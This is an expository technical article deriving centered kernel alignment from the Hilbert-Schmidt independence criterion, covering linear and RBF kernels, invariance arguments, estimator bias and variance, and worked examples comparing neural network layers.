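# Centered kernel alignment: derivation, linear and RBF kernels, and how to estimate it

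## Comparing two layers through the similarities between examples

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score for how similarly two neural network layers arrange the same inputs. The layers may come from the same network or from two networks that differ in size, design or training data. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues took the score from earlier work on kernel methods and proposed using it to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers have since used it to study whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar internal representations, and neuroscientists apply close relatives of it to brain recordings. CKA is a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for detecting dependence between two variables.

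### Activation matrices and the trouble with matching neurons

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs one number, its activation, for every input. Running n examples through the network and recording the activations of a layer with p neurons gives an n-by-p matrix X. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one example, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation as this activation matrix. A second layer with q neurons, run on the same n examples, gives an n-by-q matrix Y.

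The rows of X and Y correspond because the examples are the same, but the columns do not correspond. If the neurons of a hidden layer are reordered along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry for networks of any depth. There is therefore no reason to expect column 5 to hold the same feature in two training runs. If p and q differ, the columns cannot be paired one-to-one at all.

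Even the best pairing of units between two networks leaves many without a close match. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts and correlated the units of one with the units of another over the ImageNet validation images. In the first layer, some units had a nearly perfect partner, while for others the best partner correlated at only about 0.3. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for a family of face patterns while another uses five. A one-to-one pairing would then leave the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, even though the two sets of filters represent the same patterns. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) found almost no single neurons, or small groups of neurons, that learned similar representations in two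 networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found much the same in language models. Their paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared models from five random seeds on 100 million tokens of text. In one medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had counterparts whose correlation exceeded a randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5.

Single neurons in different networks do sometimes correspond. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, found that the tuning of individual units recurs across networks more than chance would produce, even in deep layers. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a stronger result for an idealised case. If linear maps (plus a constant shift) relate two networks at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of every neuron, then the neurons must match except for their order and scale. Networks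 with spare or duplicate neurons don't meet that condition, so pairing neurons is a poor basis for a general-purpose score.

### From neurons to pairs of examples

The alternative is to measure how similar each pair of examples is within each layer, and then to compare the two sets of similarities. Take three photographs, of a cat, a dog and a truck. A layer of two neurons responds with (1, 1) to the cat, (1, −1) to the dog and (−2, 0) to the truck. A second layer has a single neuron, which responds with 2, 1 and −3. The dot product, which multiplies activations neuron by neuron and adds up the results, gives a similarity for every pair:

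| Pair | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| cat, cat | 2 | 4 |
| dog, dog | 2 | 1 |
| truck, truck | 4 | 9 |
| cat, dog | 0 | 2 |
| cat, truck | −2 | −6 |
| dog, truck | −2 | −3 |

The two lists have the same length although the layers have different widths, and we did not have to match neurons between the layers. Both layers separate the truck from the animals, but they differ in how similar the cat and the dog are. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared two sets of relations among the same objects under the name "second-order isomorphism". Neuroscientists call it representational similarity analysis.

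A kernel generalises the dot product. It is a function that measures the similarity of two examples by mapping them into a feature space and taking their inner product there (a dot product, possibly in infinitely many dimensions). The plain dot product is the linear kernel, and its feature space is the activation space itself. The n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of examples is the Gram matrix, K for the first layer and L for the second. With linear kernels, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the linear Gram matrix as a sum with one term per neuron, where each term is the neuron's column multiplied by its own transpose. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so renumbering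 the neurons leaves K unchanged.

Raw dot products have a defect. Add 10 to the first neuron's activation on every photograph, and the similarity of cat and dog jumps from 0 to 120 and that of cat and truck from −2 to 88, though the neuron distinguishes the photographs no better than before. Centering removes such offsets. The centering matrix is H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the n-by-n matrix of ones. Multiplying X by H subtracts from each column its mean. The product HKH does the corresponding job on the Gram matrix: it subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. For the linear kernel HKH is exactly the Gram matrix of the centered activations HX, a result that *SOTAlign* (2026) lists among the classical facts about CKA. For any other kernel HKH removes the mean in feature space, and nobody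 has to compute the features. Take X and Y as centered from now on, which is also the convention of Kornblith and colleagues. (The activations in the example already are.)

An eigenvector of K is a vector v that K only rescales, so that Kv = λv, and the scale factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a centered linear Gram matrix, each eigenvector is a pattern across examples, called a principal component of the layer, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the layer's variation follows that pattern. In the two-neuron layer, the pattern (1, 1, −2) separates the animals from the truck and has eigenvalue 6, while the pattern (1, −1, 0) separates the cat from the dog and has eigenvalue 2.

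### What a score should ignore

Kornblith and colleagues want a score that stays the same under orthogonal transformations and changes of overall scale. An orthogonal transformation is a rotation or reflection of activation space, and reordering the neurons is a special case. It replaces X by XU, where UUᵀ = I, and leaves the Gram matrix unchanged because (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. A change of overall scale multiplies every entry of the Gram matrix by the same constant, which normalisation can cancel. They also justify ignoring rotations by how networks train. If the initial weights have no preferred direction, a network that learns with a fixed rotation inserted into its activations follows the same distribution of training paths as one without.

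*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* rejects invariance to every invertible linear map, X → XA. Such a map can stretch one direction and squeeze another. Tripling the second neuron's activations in the example lowers the similarity of cat and dog from 0 to −8 but leaves that of cat and truck at −2.

A similarity score could reasonably ignore these invertible linear maps too. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach. It treats a neuron as the vector of its responses over the dataset and a layer as the subspace those vectors span, which an invertible map of the neurons does not change. It then compares subspaces by canonical correlation analysis, a rival measure. The practical argument for ignoring these maps is that the rest of the network can undo them. The next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, and replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives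 the same product, XAA⁻¹W = XW.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied this substitution to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Every prediction stayed the same, and the network's raw outputs changed by at most about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of examples (the dot product divided by both lengths) changed by 0.13 on average, and each example kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours. The table of similarities therefore depends on more than the function the network computes.

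A theorem counts against this. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, so an n-by-p matrix can have rank n only if p is at least n.

**Theorem 1 (Kornblith and colleagues).** Let X and Y be n-by-p matrices of rank n. If a score s satisfies s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z) for every invertible A and every Z, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that maps X to Y. We add p − n rows beneath the n rows of X, chosen to form a basis for the space orthogonal to them. The resulting p-by-p matrix X⁺ has independent rows, so it is invertible. We enlarge Y to Y⁺ in the same way and set A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. Then A is invertible and X⁺A = Y⁺. The top n rows of this equation give XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

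A linear map plus a shift can carry any triangle in the plane onto any other, so a score that is unchanged by those operations cannot distinguish one arrangement of three examples on two neurons from another, unless the points fall on a line. The same happens with n examples once the layer has enough neurons for a linear map to move each example independently. This takes n neurons, or n − 1 if the data are centered, because centered rows sum to zero and any n − 1 of them determine the last. In a layer with more neurons than examples, the score would therefore be the same for a trained network and for random noise. Such layers are common, and Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than their training set has examples.

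For wide layers, the theorem is a decisive argument against full invariance, though SVCCA partly avoids it because it first discards the directions of least variance and so is not fully invariant. The theorem does not apply to a layer of 500 neurons and 50,000 examples, where Kornblith and colleagues argue against full invariance on other grounds. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to stretching; in the linear case it learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks from different random starts also develop similar large principal components. A score that disregards scale gives the same value whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones.

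In networks of ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise, doubling one neuron's output and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* counts this rescaling, together with reordering, as the main source of ambiguity in the parameters of fully connected ReLU networks. This is a reason to want a similarity score that ignores the rescaling of single neurons as well as rotations. However, Kornblith and colleagues observe that such a score must ignore all invertible linear maps, because every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a stretch along the axes, followed by another rotation or reflection.

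A score based on comparing Gram matrices can therefore change while the network's function stays the same. Theiss and colleagues constructed small ReLU networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices, as well as networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones. They did this by adding neurons whose outputs the next layer doesn't use, duplicating neurons and rescaling them. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) draws on work that treats the set of changes that don't affect a measure as part of its scientific meaning. That seems right, since different invariances suit different questions. Raghu's invariance suits the question of what a following layer could extract, given enough examples. The narrower invariance suits the question of how a layer arranges its inputs, which is the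 only one of the two that CKA addresses.

### The identity behind the score

We can compare two Gram matrices by taking their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when pairs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. For the three photographs, the inner product is 8 + 2 + 36 + 2 × (0 + 12 + 6) = 82. The factor of 2 is there because each pair of different photographs appears on both sides of the diagonal.

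Two more definitions are necessary. The trace of a square matrix, tr(A), is the sum of its diagonal entries, and tr(AB) = tr(BA) whenever both products exist. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of A, so ‖A‖² = tr(AAᵀ). The identity is then

⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The first equality holds because Gram matrices are symmetric, so the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The second holds because moving the final Yᵀ to the front doesn't change the trace. This gives tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = tr((YᵀX)(YᵀX)ᵀ), which is ‖YᵀX‖² by definition.

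In the example, YᵀX has two entries, and each pairs a neuron in the first layer with the second layer's only neuron. The entries are 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 and 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and their squares add up to 82.

The left side of the identity compares examples, and the right side compares neurons. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies the activations of a neuron in one layer by those of a neuron in the other and sums over the examples. Since the columns have mean zero, dividing this sum by n − 1 gives the covariance of the two neurons, which measures how much they vary together. So tr(XXᵀYYᵀ)/(n − 1)² is the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Because every pair is included, there is no need to match each neuron with a single partner. Using YᵀX also takes less computation when examples far outnumber neurons. With 10,000 examples and two layers of 512 neurons,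 YᵀX has 262,144 entries, while each Gram matrix has 100 million.

### Population values and estimates

All these quantities depend on which n examples are used. Researchers usually want the population value, which is the value they would get from unlimited examples drawn from the same source, such as all natural photographs. A value computed from n examples is an estimate of the population value, and its error has two components. Variance measures how much the estimate scatters from one sample of examples to the next. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many samples and the population value. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Averaging the estimates from many small samples reduces the variance but not the bias.

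Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a finite sample is right on average for every source of data. A correction can reduce the bias, but it often increases the variance.

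## The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The simplest case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the sum of squared covariances between the neurons of two layers. HSIC dates from 2005 and, according to Kornblith and colleagues, was originally designed to test whether two sets of variables are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

Covariance alone is a poor test of independence. Suppose an input takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. One layer has a single neuron that outputs the input, x = (−1, 0, 1), and another has a single neuron that outputs its square, y = (1, 0, 1). Then x determines y, but their covariance is zero because the contributions of −1 and 1 cancel. HSIC can detect such dependence by taking covariances between features of x and features of y.

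### From a covariance matrix to an operator

Let x and y be the activations of two layers on one random example, written as columns with p and q entries. Their cross-covariance matrix is

C = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])ᵀ],

where E denotes the average over the whole population of examples. Its squared Frobenius norm ‖C‖² is the sum of squared covariances, now taken over the whole population, and it is zero only if every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other.

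To detect that y = x², we can describe x by two features, φ(x) = (x, x²), and leave y as it is. C then has two entries: the covariance of x with y, which is still 0, and the covariance of x² with y, which is the variance of y, 2/9. The squared norm of C rises from 0 to 4/81. The corresponding kernel is k(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′².

We chose that feature because we already knew the answer. Some kernels make the choice unnecessary because they correspond to infinitely many features. The most common is the radial basis function (RBF) or Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), whose bandwidth σ sets which distances count as near. Let φ and ψ be the feature maps of two kernels k and l, and let μ and ν be the population means of φ(x) and ψ(y). With infinitely many features the matrix C becomes an operator, a linear map from one feature space to the other:

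C = E[(φ(x) − μ) ⊗ (ψ(y) − ν)].

The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, which generalises multiplying a column by a row. The operator u ⊗ v takes a vector w to u multiplied by the number ⟨v, w⟩.

Each vector f in the feature space of k defines a function of the activations, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and each vector g in the feature space of l defines a function g(y) in the same way. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, define the cross-covariance operator C by the property that ⟨f, Cg⟩ is the covariance of f(x) and g(y). C therefore determines the covariance of every such pair of functions, including nonlinear ones.

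The Hilbert-Schmidt norm extends the Frobenius norm to operators. Choose perpendicular unit vectors f₁, f₂, … that span the first feature space and g₁, g₂, … that span the second, and add up the squares of ⟨fᵢ, Cgⱼ⟩ over all i and j. The total is the same whichever vectors we choose, and its square root is the norm. HSIC is the total itself:

HSIC(x, y) = ‖C‖²_HS.

An alternative measure is the largest covariance between f(x) and g(y) over all f and g of length 1, which equals the largest singular value of C. HSIC is the sum of the squares of all the singular values. It reduces to averages of kernel values, so computing it requires no search for the best pair of functions.

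### Three averages of kernel values

We cannot list infinitely many features, but we need only their inner products. The inner product of two outer products factorises: ⟨u ⊗ v, u′ ⊗ v′⟩ = ⟨u, u′⟩⟨v, v′⟩. The squared length of an average is also an average over two independent draws: ‖E[z]‖² = E[⟨z, z′⟩]. Let x′ and y′ be the two layers' activations on a second, independent example. Multiplying out the definition of C gives

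C = E[φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y)] − μ ⊗ ν.

Write a(x) for the average of k(x, x′) over all x′, and b(y) for the average of l(y, y′) over all y′. Squaring the norm of the difference then gives

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] − 2E[a(x) b(y)].

The first term is the population counterpart of the inner product of two uncentered Gram matrices. The other terms correct for a high overall level of similarity and for examples that are similar to everything in both layers, either of which would inflate the first term.

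Centering does the same job in one step. The centered kernel is

k_c(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − a(x) − a(x′) + E[k(x, x′)],

which is the inner product of φ(x) − μ and φ(x′) − μ. It is the population counterpart of HKH. For any fixed x, the average of k_c(x, x′) over x′ is zero. Define l_c in the same way. Then

HSIC = E[k_c(x, x′) l_c(y, y′)].

To see why, we can compare l_c with l. They differ by b(y), b(y′) and a constant, each of which involves at most one of the two examples. Multiplying such a term by k_c and averaging over the other example gives zero, so replacing l_c by l leaves the expectation unchanged. Expanding k_c in E[k_c(x, x′) l(y, y′)] then gives E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] − 2E[a(x) b(y)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)], which contains the three averages above.

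Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga (2026), in *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data*, use this form to show that HSIC is zero when x and y are independent. In that case the expected product factors into E[k_c] times E[l_c], and both are zero because the kernels are centered.

### The squared variable under two kernels

We can now return to x = (−1, 0, 1) and y = x², treating the three equally likely inputs as the whole population. With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance, which is 0. For the RBF kernel, set the bandwidth to 1. This is the median distance between inputs in both variables: the distances are 1, 1 and 2 for x, and 1, 1 and 0 for y. The kernel values are:

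| Pair of inputs | RBF kernel on x | RBF kernel on y |
|---|---|---|
| any input with itself | 1 | 1 |
| −1 and 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.135 | 1 |

Each expectation runs over all nine ordered pairs, including each input with itself. The average product of the two kernels is 0.5269. The product of their averages is 0.6330 × 0.8251 = 0.5223, and E[a(x) b(y)] is 0.5177. So HSIC = 0.5269 + 0.5223 − 2 × 0.5177 = 0.0138. The same calculation gives 0.0893 for x with itself and 0.0306 for y with itself. CKA divides HSIC by the geometric mean of these two values, which gives about 0.26.

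The eigenvectors of the centered Gram matrices explain the difference between the kernels. With a linear kernel, the matrix for x contains only the pattern (−1, 0, 1), which separates the two ends, and the matrix for y contains only (1, −2, 1), which separates the middle from the ends. These patterns are perpendicular, so the inner product of the matrices is zero. The RBF kernel on x produces both patterns, with eigenvalues 0.86 and 0.236 respectively. The RBF kernel on y produces only the second, with eigenvalue 0.525. The shared pattern gives HSIC = 0.236 × 0.525 / 9, which is again 0.0138.

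### The standard estimator

In practice we have a sample of n examples. The standard estimator, HSIC0, is

HSIC0 = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

The two copies of H center the Gram matrix L. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) show in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* that centering K as well would not change the trace. Subtracting the mean from centered data has no effect, so H² = H and tr(KHLH) = tr(HKH · HLH). The trace is therefore the inner product of the two centered Gram matrices, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Dividing by (n − 1)² makes it roughly an average.

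Some statisticians, including Gretton and colleagues, divide by n² instead. With 100 examples the two versions differ by 2%, and the factor cancels in CKA. The calculation for the three inputs used n² = 9 because those inputs were the whole population. If they were a sample from a larger population, HSIC0 would be 0.031.

HSIC0 is biased because the sum includes every example paired with itself, whereas the population formula uses two independent examples. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the variables are independent, the population value is zero, but Gretton and colleagues calculate that the average estimate is the total variance of the features of x times the total variance of the features of y, divided by n. An unbiased estimator, HSIC1, leaves out the self-pairs.

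The random error usually shrinks more slowly than the bias. When x and y are dependent, the difference between HSIC0 and the population value typically falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. When they are independent, the whole estimate falls towards zero at the faster rate of 1/n. No estimator can improve on the 1/√n rate in general for kernels such as the RBF. In *The Minimax Rate of HSIC Estimation for Translation-Invariant Kernels*, Kalinke and Szabó (2024) prove that for any estimator there are distributions on which the error exceeds a constant divided by √n with probability at least about 0.1. They define HSIC as the norm of C rather than its square, so their theorem concerns the square root of HSIC as defined here.

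Because HSIC0 is positive even for independent variables, a test of independence needs a threshold. One way to set it is to shuffle only the rows of Y many times and recompute HSIC0 each time. Shuffling destroys any dependence between X and Y, so the recomputed values are typical of independent variables. The test rejects independence if the original value exceeds 95% of them.

Gretton and colleagues tested HSIC on pairs of variables that were dependent but uncorrelated. They made each pair by rotating two independent variables through an angle, adding dimensions of random noise to each, and then mixing the dimensions within each. With four dimensions per variable, they also tried a test that divides the space into cells and counts the points in each. It never detected the dependence, even with 2,048 samples. The HSIC tests were unreliable at small angles, where the dependence is weak, but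 generally succeeded as the angle approached 45 degrees.

### When zero means independence

A population HSIC of zero implies independence only if the kernels supply enough features. If HSIC is zero, f(x) and g(y) have zero covariance for every f and g in the two feature spaces. A universal kernel's functions can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as we like. With two universal kernels, f and g can therefore come arbitrarily close to functions that equal 1 on a chosen set of activations and 0 elsewhere. Zero covariance then means that, for any pair of sets, the probability that x falls in one and y in the other is the product of the two separate probabilities, which is the definition of independence.

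HSIC detects every form of dependence under a weaker condition, that each kernel is characteristic for its own variable. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions of x have the same average feature vector E[φ(x)]. Gretton (2015) showed this result for a broad class of kernels in *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test*, and Diz-Castro and colleagues removed most of the remaining technical restrictions. The RBF kernel is characteristic at every bandwidth, as Ramdas and Wehbe (2014) point out in *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*.

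The linear kernel is not characteristic, because its average feature vector is the mean, and many distributions have the same mean. Linear HSIC therefore measures only second-order dependence, which appears in the covariances. A value of zero does imply independence if x and y are jointly Gaussian, because covariances then capture all the dependence. But neural activations need not be Gaussian, and many ordinary measurements are not. Ramdas and Wehbe describe 35 measurements of how much light passes through a material at different wavelengths. A plot shows a clear curve, but the correlation is 0.035.

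HSIC can be zero for dependent variables if one kernel is linear, even when the other is characteristic. Gretton considers points spread evenly around a circle centered on the origin, with a characteristic kernel on the horizontal coordinate and a linear kernel on the vertical one. The coordinates are dependent, since a point at the far right must have height zero. But the average height is zero at every horizontal position, so HSIC is zero. Diz-Castro and colleagues prove more generally that, with a characteristic kernel on x and a linear kernel on y, HSIC is zero exactly when the average of y is the same at every value of x.

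In the three-input example, HSIC depends on which variable has the linear kernel. With an RBF kernel on x and a linear kernel on y, HSIC is positive (0.0175) because the average of y changes with x. With the kernels swapped, it is 0 because the average of x is 0 whether y is 0 or 1.

### Two equivalent measures

HSIC is also the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the joint distribution of x and y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. MMD is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it equals the distance between their average feature vectors. In C = E[φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y)] − μ ⊗ ν, the first term is the average feature vector of the pairs (x, y) as they occur, under the product kernel k(x, x′) l(y, y′). The second term is the average for pairs in which x and y come from unrelated examples. For two layers, HSIC compares pairs of activations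 on the same photograph with pairs of activations on two photographs picked at random.

Distance covariance, which statisticians developed separately, also belongs to this family. To compute its square, replace k(x, x′) and l(y, y′) in the three-average formula with the ordinary distances ‖x − x′‖ and ‖y − y′‖. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that the result is exactly four times HSIC with the kernel

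k(x, x′) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖)

and the matching kernel for y. The terms ‖x‖ and ‖x′‖ each involve a single example, so centering removes them and leaves −½ times the centered distance. Multiplying the two kernels gives a factor of ¼. In the three-input example, the squared distance covariance is 8/81 and HSIC with these kernels is 2/81, or about 0.025.

If we square every distance in this kernel, it becomes the dot product. Linear HSIC and distance covariance therefore differ only in the power to which they raise distances, but only distance covariance detects the relation y = x². Sejdinovic and colleagues tried a range of powers on artificial data. On the rotated variables that Gretton and colleagues had used, an RBF kernel with the median distance as its bandwidth detected dependence more often than ordinary distance covariance did, but raising distances to the power ⅓ worked better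 than either. On data with a rapidly oscillating dependence, ordinary distance covariance beat the RBF kernel. The RBF kernel and the distance kernels with powers 1 and ⅓ all detect any dependence given unlimited data, so we can't use the theory of characteristic kernels to choose among them for a finite sample.

### Why HSIC is not mutual information

Mutual information also equals zero exactly when two variables are independent. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, usually in bits. For discrete variables, it is the average of log[p(x, y)/(p(x) p(y))], where p denotes probability. In the three-input example, y is 1 with probability ⅔ and 0 with probability ⅓, so its uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Knowing x removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

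Exchanging the values 0 and 1 in x changes its values for the three inputs to −1, 1 and 0. The recoded x still identifies each input, and the mutual information is still 0.92 bits. But linear HSIC rises from 0 to 1/9, and RBF HSIC with bandwidth 1 rises from 0.014 to 0.041. HSIC therefore lacks two properties of mutual information that *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists: invertible transformations leave mutual information unchanged, and processing one variable cannot increase it.

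No formula can convert between HSIC and mutual information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves this using two pairs of variables with different mutual information. Shrinking one variable in each pair can give both pairs the same HSIC, but their mutual information still differs because rescaling does not affect it. According to *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test* (2025), HSIC also has no general upper limit of 1 and does not reach 1 when one variable determines the other.

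*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) reviews a 2007 result that a normalised HSIC equals a variant of mutual information, with a chi-squared divergence in place of the usual logarithmic one. CKA normalises HSIC differently, so this result does not justify reading a CKA score as shared information.

HSIC is easier to estimate than mutual information when the variables have many dimensions. It is also better suited to comparing layers. If two layers each give a different response to each input in a finite set, either layer's response identifies the input and therefore the other layer's response. Their mutual information is then as large as it can be, even if one network is trained and the other is random. Measures that ignore all invertible linear maps have a weaker form of this problem.

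### From detecting dependence to measuring a match

Two layers that receive the same inputs are almost never independent, because both sets of activations are functions of the input. They would be independent only in unusual cases, such as when one layer responds only to colour, the other responds only to shape, and colour and shape vary independently across the images. With enough examples, a test with characteristic kernels would detect dependence between almost any two layers, including layers of untrained networks. Kornblith and colleagues therefore use the size of HSIC to measure how well the two layers' tables of similarities match, rather than to test for independence.

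The theorems about independence offer little support for this use because they concern only the value zero. They don't imply that a pair of layers with twice the HSIC of another pair is twice as similar. The inputs also contribute to the match, since two photographs with nearly identical pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found that CKA was no higher for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version than for two random networks. After a correction for similarities among the inputs, the random pair scored much lower than the trained pair. Klabunde and colleagues similarly report that two random networks had a higher CKA score than two networks trained for the same task.

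The change of purpose also changes what we should want from a kernel. An independence test fails if it doesn't detect the dependence in y = x². When comparing two layers, however, a score of zero is defensible because x places −1 and 1 at opposite ends of a line, while y gives them the same value. An RBF score of 0.26 is also defensible, because both layers separate the middle input from the ends to some degree. The linear kernel's failure to detect nonlinear dependence is therefore not enough to rule it out for comparing layers.

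HSIC also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation in one layer by 10 multiplies linear HSIC by 100, even though the relative distances between the inputs' activations don't change.

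## From the criterion to centered kernel alignment

Linear HSIC grows with the scale of the activations, so a high value can mean that two layers match well, or only that one of them has large activations. When Kornblith and colleagues tried to match corresponding layers of separately trained networks, unnormalised HSIC did far worse than the normalised score.

### Dividing by the self-terms

Statisticians solve the same problem for two single variables by dividing their covariance by the product of their standard deviations, which gives the correlation. For layers, the HSIC of a layer with itself takes the place of the variance. Centered kernel alignment is

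CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

Doubling the first layer's activations multiplies a linear K by 4, which multiplies HSIC(K, L) by 4 and HSIC(K, K) by 16. CKA divides by the square root of HSIC(K, K), so the factors of 4 cancel and CKA stays the same. With an RBF kernel, the scale cancels only if the bandwidth doubles too.

If we use the standard estimator HSIC0, the factors of (n − 1)² cancel too. Write K_c for HKH and L_c for HLH. Then

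CKA(K, L) = ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ / (‖K_c‖ ‖L_c‖).

Suppose we string out the n² entries of each centered Gram matrix into one long vector. The formula is then the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, which is the cosine of the angle between them. For linear kernels and centered activations, it also has a form in terms of neurons:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

For the three photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck, the inner product of the two Gram matrices was 82. The squared entries of the first matrix add up to 40 and those of the second to 196. CKA is therefore 82/√(40 × 196), or 0.93, which corresponds to an angle of 22 degrees. If we double the second layer's activations, the numerator rises to 328 and the second sum to 3,136, but the score is still 0.93.

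The population value replaces the sums with expectations over two independent examples: E[k_c l_c] / √(E[k_c²] E[l_c²]). Cortes and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the sample value differs from the population value by at most a constant times 1/√n.

### What 0 and 1 mean

The standard score cannot be negative. We can write any centered Gram matrix as a matrix times its own transpose, so let K_c = UUᵀ and L_c = VVᵀ. By the identity from the first section, ⟨K_c, L_c⟩ = ‖UᵀV‖², which is a sum of squares. (The corrected estimators leave out the pairing of each example with itself, so this step fails for them and their scores can fall below 0.)

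For the upper limit, divide each centered Gram matrix by its norm to get A and B, both of norm 1. Then

0 ≤ ‖A − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, B⟩ = 2 − 2 CKA,

so CKA is at most 1. The argument needs both norms to be positive. If a layer responds identically to every example, its centered Gram matrix is zero and CKA is undefined.

CKA equals 1 only when A = B, meaning one centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the other. With linear kernels, this happens exactly when one layer is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, apart from an overall rescaling and a shift. The layers can differ in width, because adding neurons that never respond leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

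CKA equals 0 only when UᵀV = 0, which means that the two layers' patterns across the examples are perpendicular. With linear kernels, the neurons of one layer are then uncorrelated with those of the other, but they can still be dependent, as x and x² are when x is symmetric around 0. At most n − 1 patterns across n centered examples can be mutually perpendicular, so two wide layers may be unable to reach 0.

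A CKA between 0 and 1 is a cosine, and we can't read it as the fraction of a representation that two layers share. Hofer and v. Mohrenschildt (2026), in *The Confidence Score*, consider eight examples in two classes of four. Under one kernel, all members of a class are alike. Under another, each example is similar to only one other member of its class, so each class consists of two pairs. The second kernel is enough to classify every example correctly from the other seven, but the CKA between the two kernels is only 0.58. If the number of examples grows and the second kernel still groups them only in pairs, CKA approaches 0.

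A score below 1 also doesn't show that one network can't use the other's representation. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the lower part of one trained image network to the upper part of another through a linear map with a shift. With a map trained for the task, even the worst join in one standard architecture kept 80% of the second network's accuracy. CKA did not reliably predict how well the joined networks performed, and its value varied among joins that worked well. This makes sense because the map could stretch some directions and shrink others, which CKA counts as differences.

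CKA is highest when the whole table of similarities matches, which can be a drawback when it is used as a training objective. *SOTAlign*, which fits image and text models into a shared space, rejects CKA for this reason. Its target similarities come from a simpler model and are only a rough guide, but maximising CKA would push the learned similarities to reproduce them.

### Where the formula came from

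Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, traces the oldest version to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who compared the results of two factor analyses by taking the cosine between their tables of scores. Ledyard Tucker later named it the congruence coefficient. Applied directly to activation matrices, it requires layers of equal width and compares each neuron with the one in the same position in the other layer. In the photograph example, the first layer's two neurons have responses (1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0). Swapping them gives a layer whose congruence with the original is 0, although only their numbering has changed.

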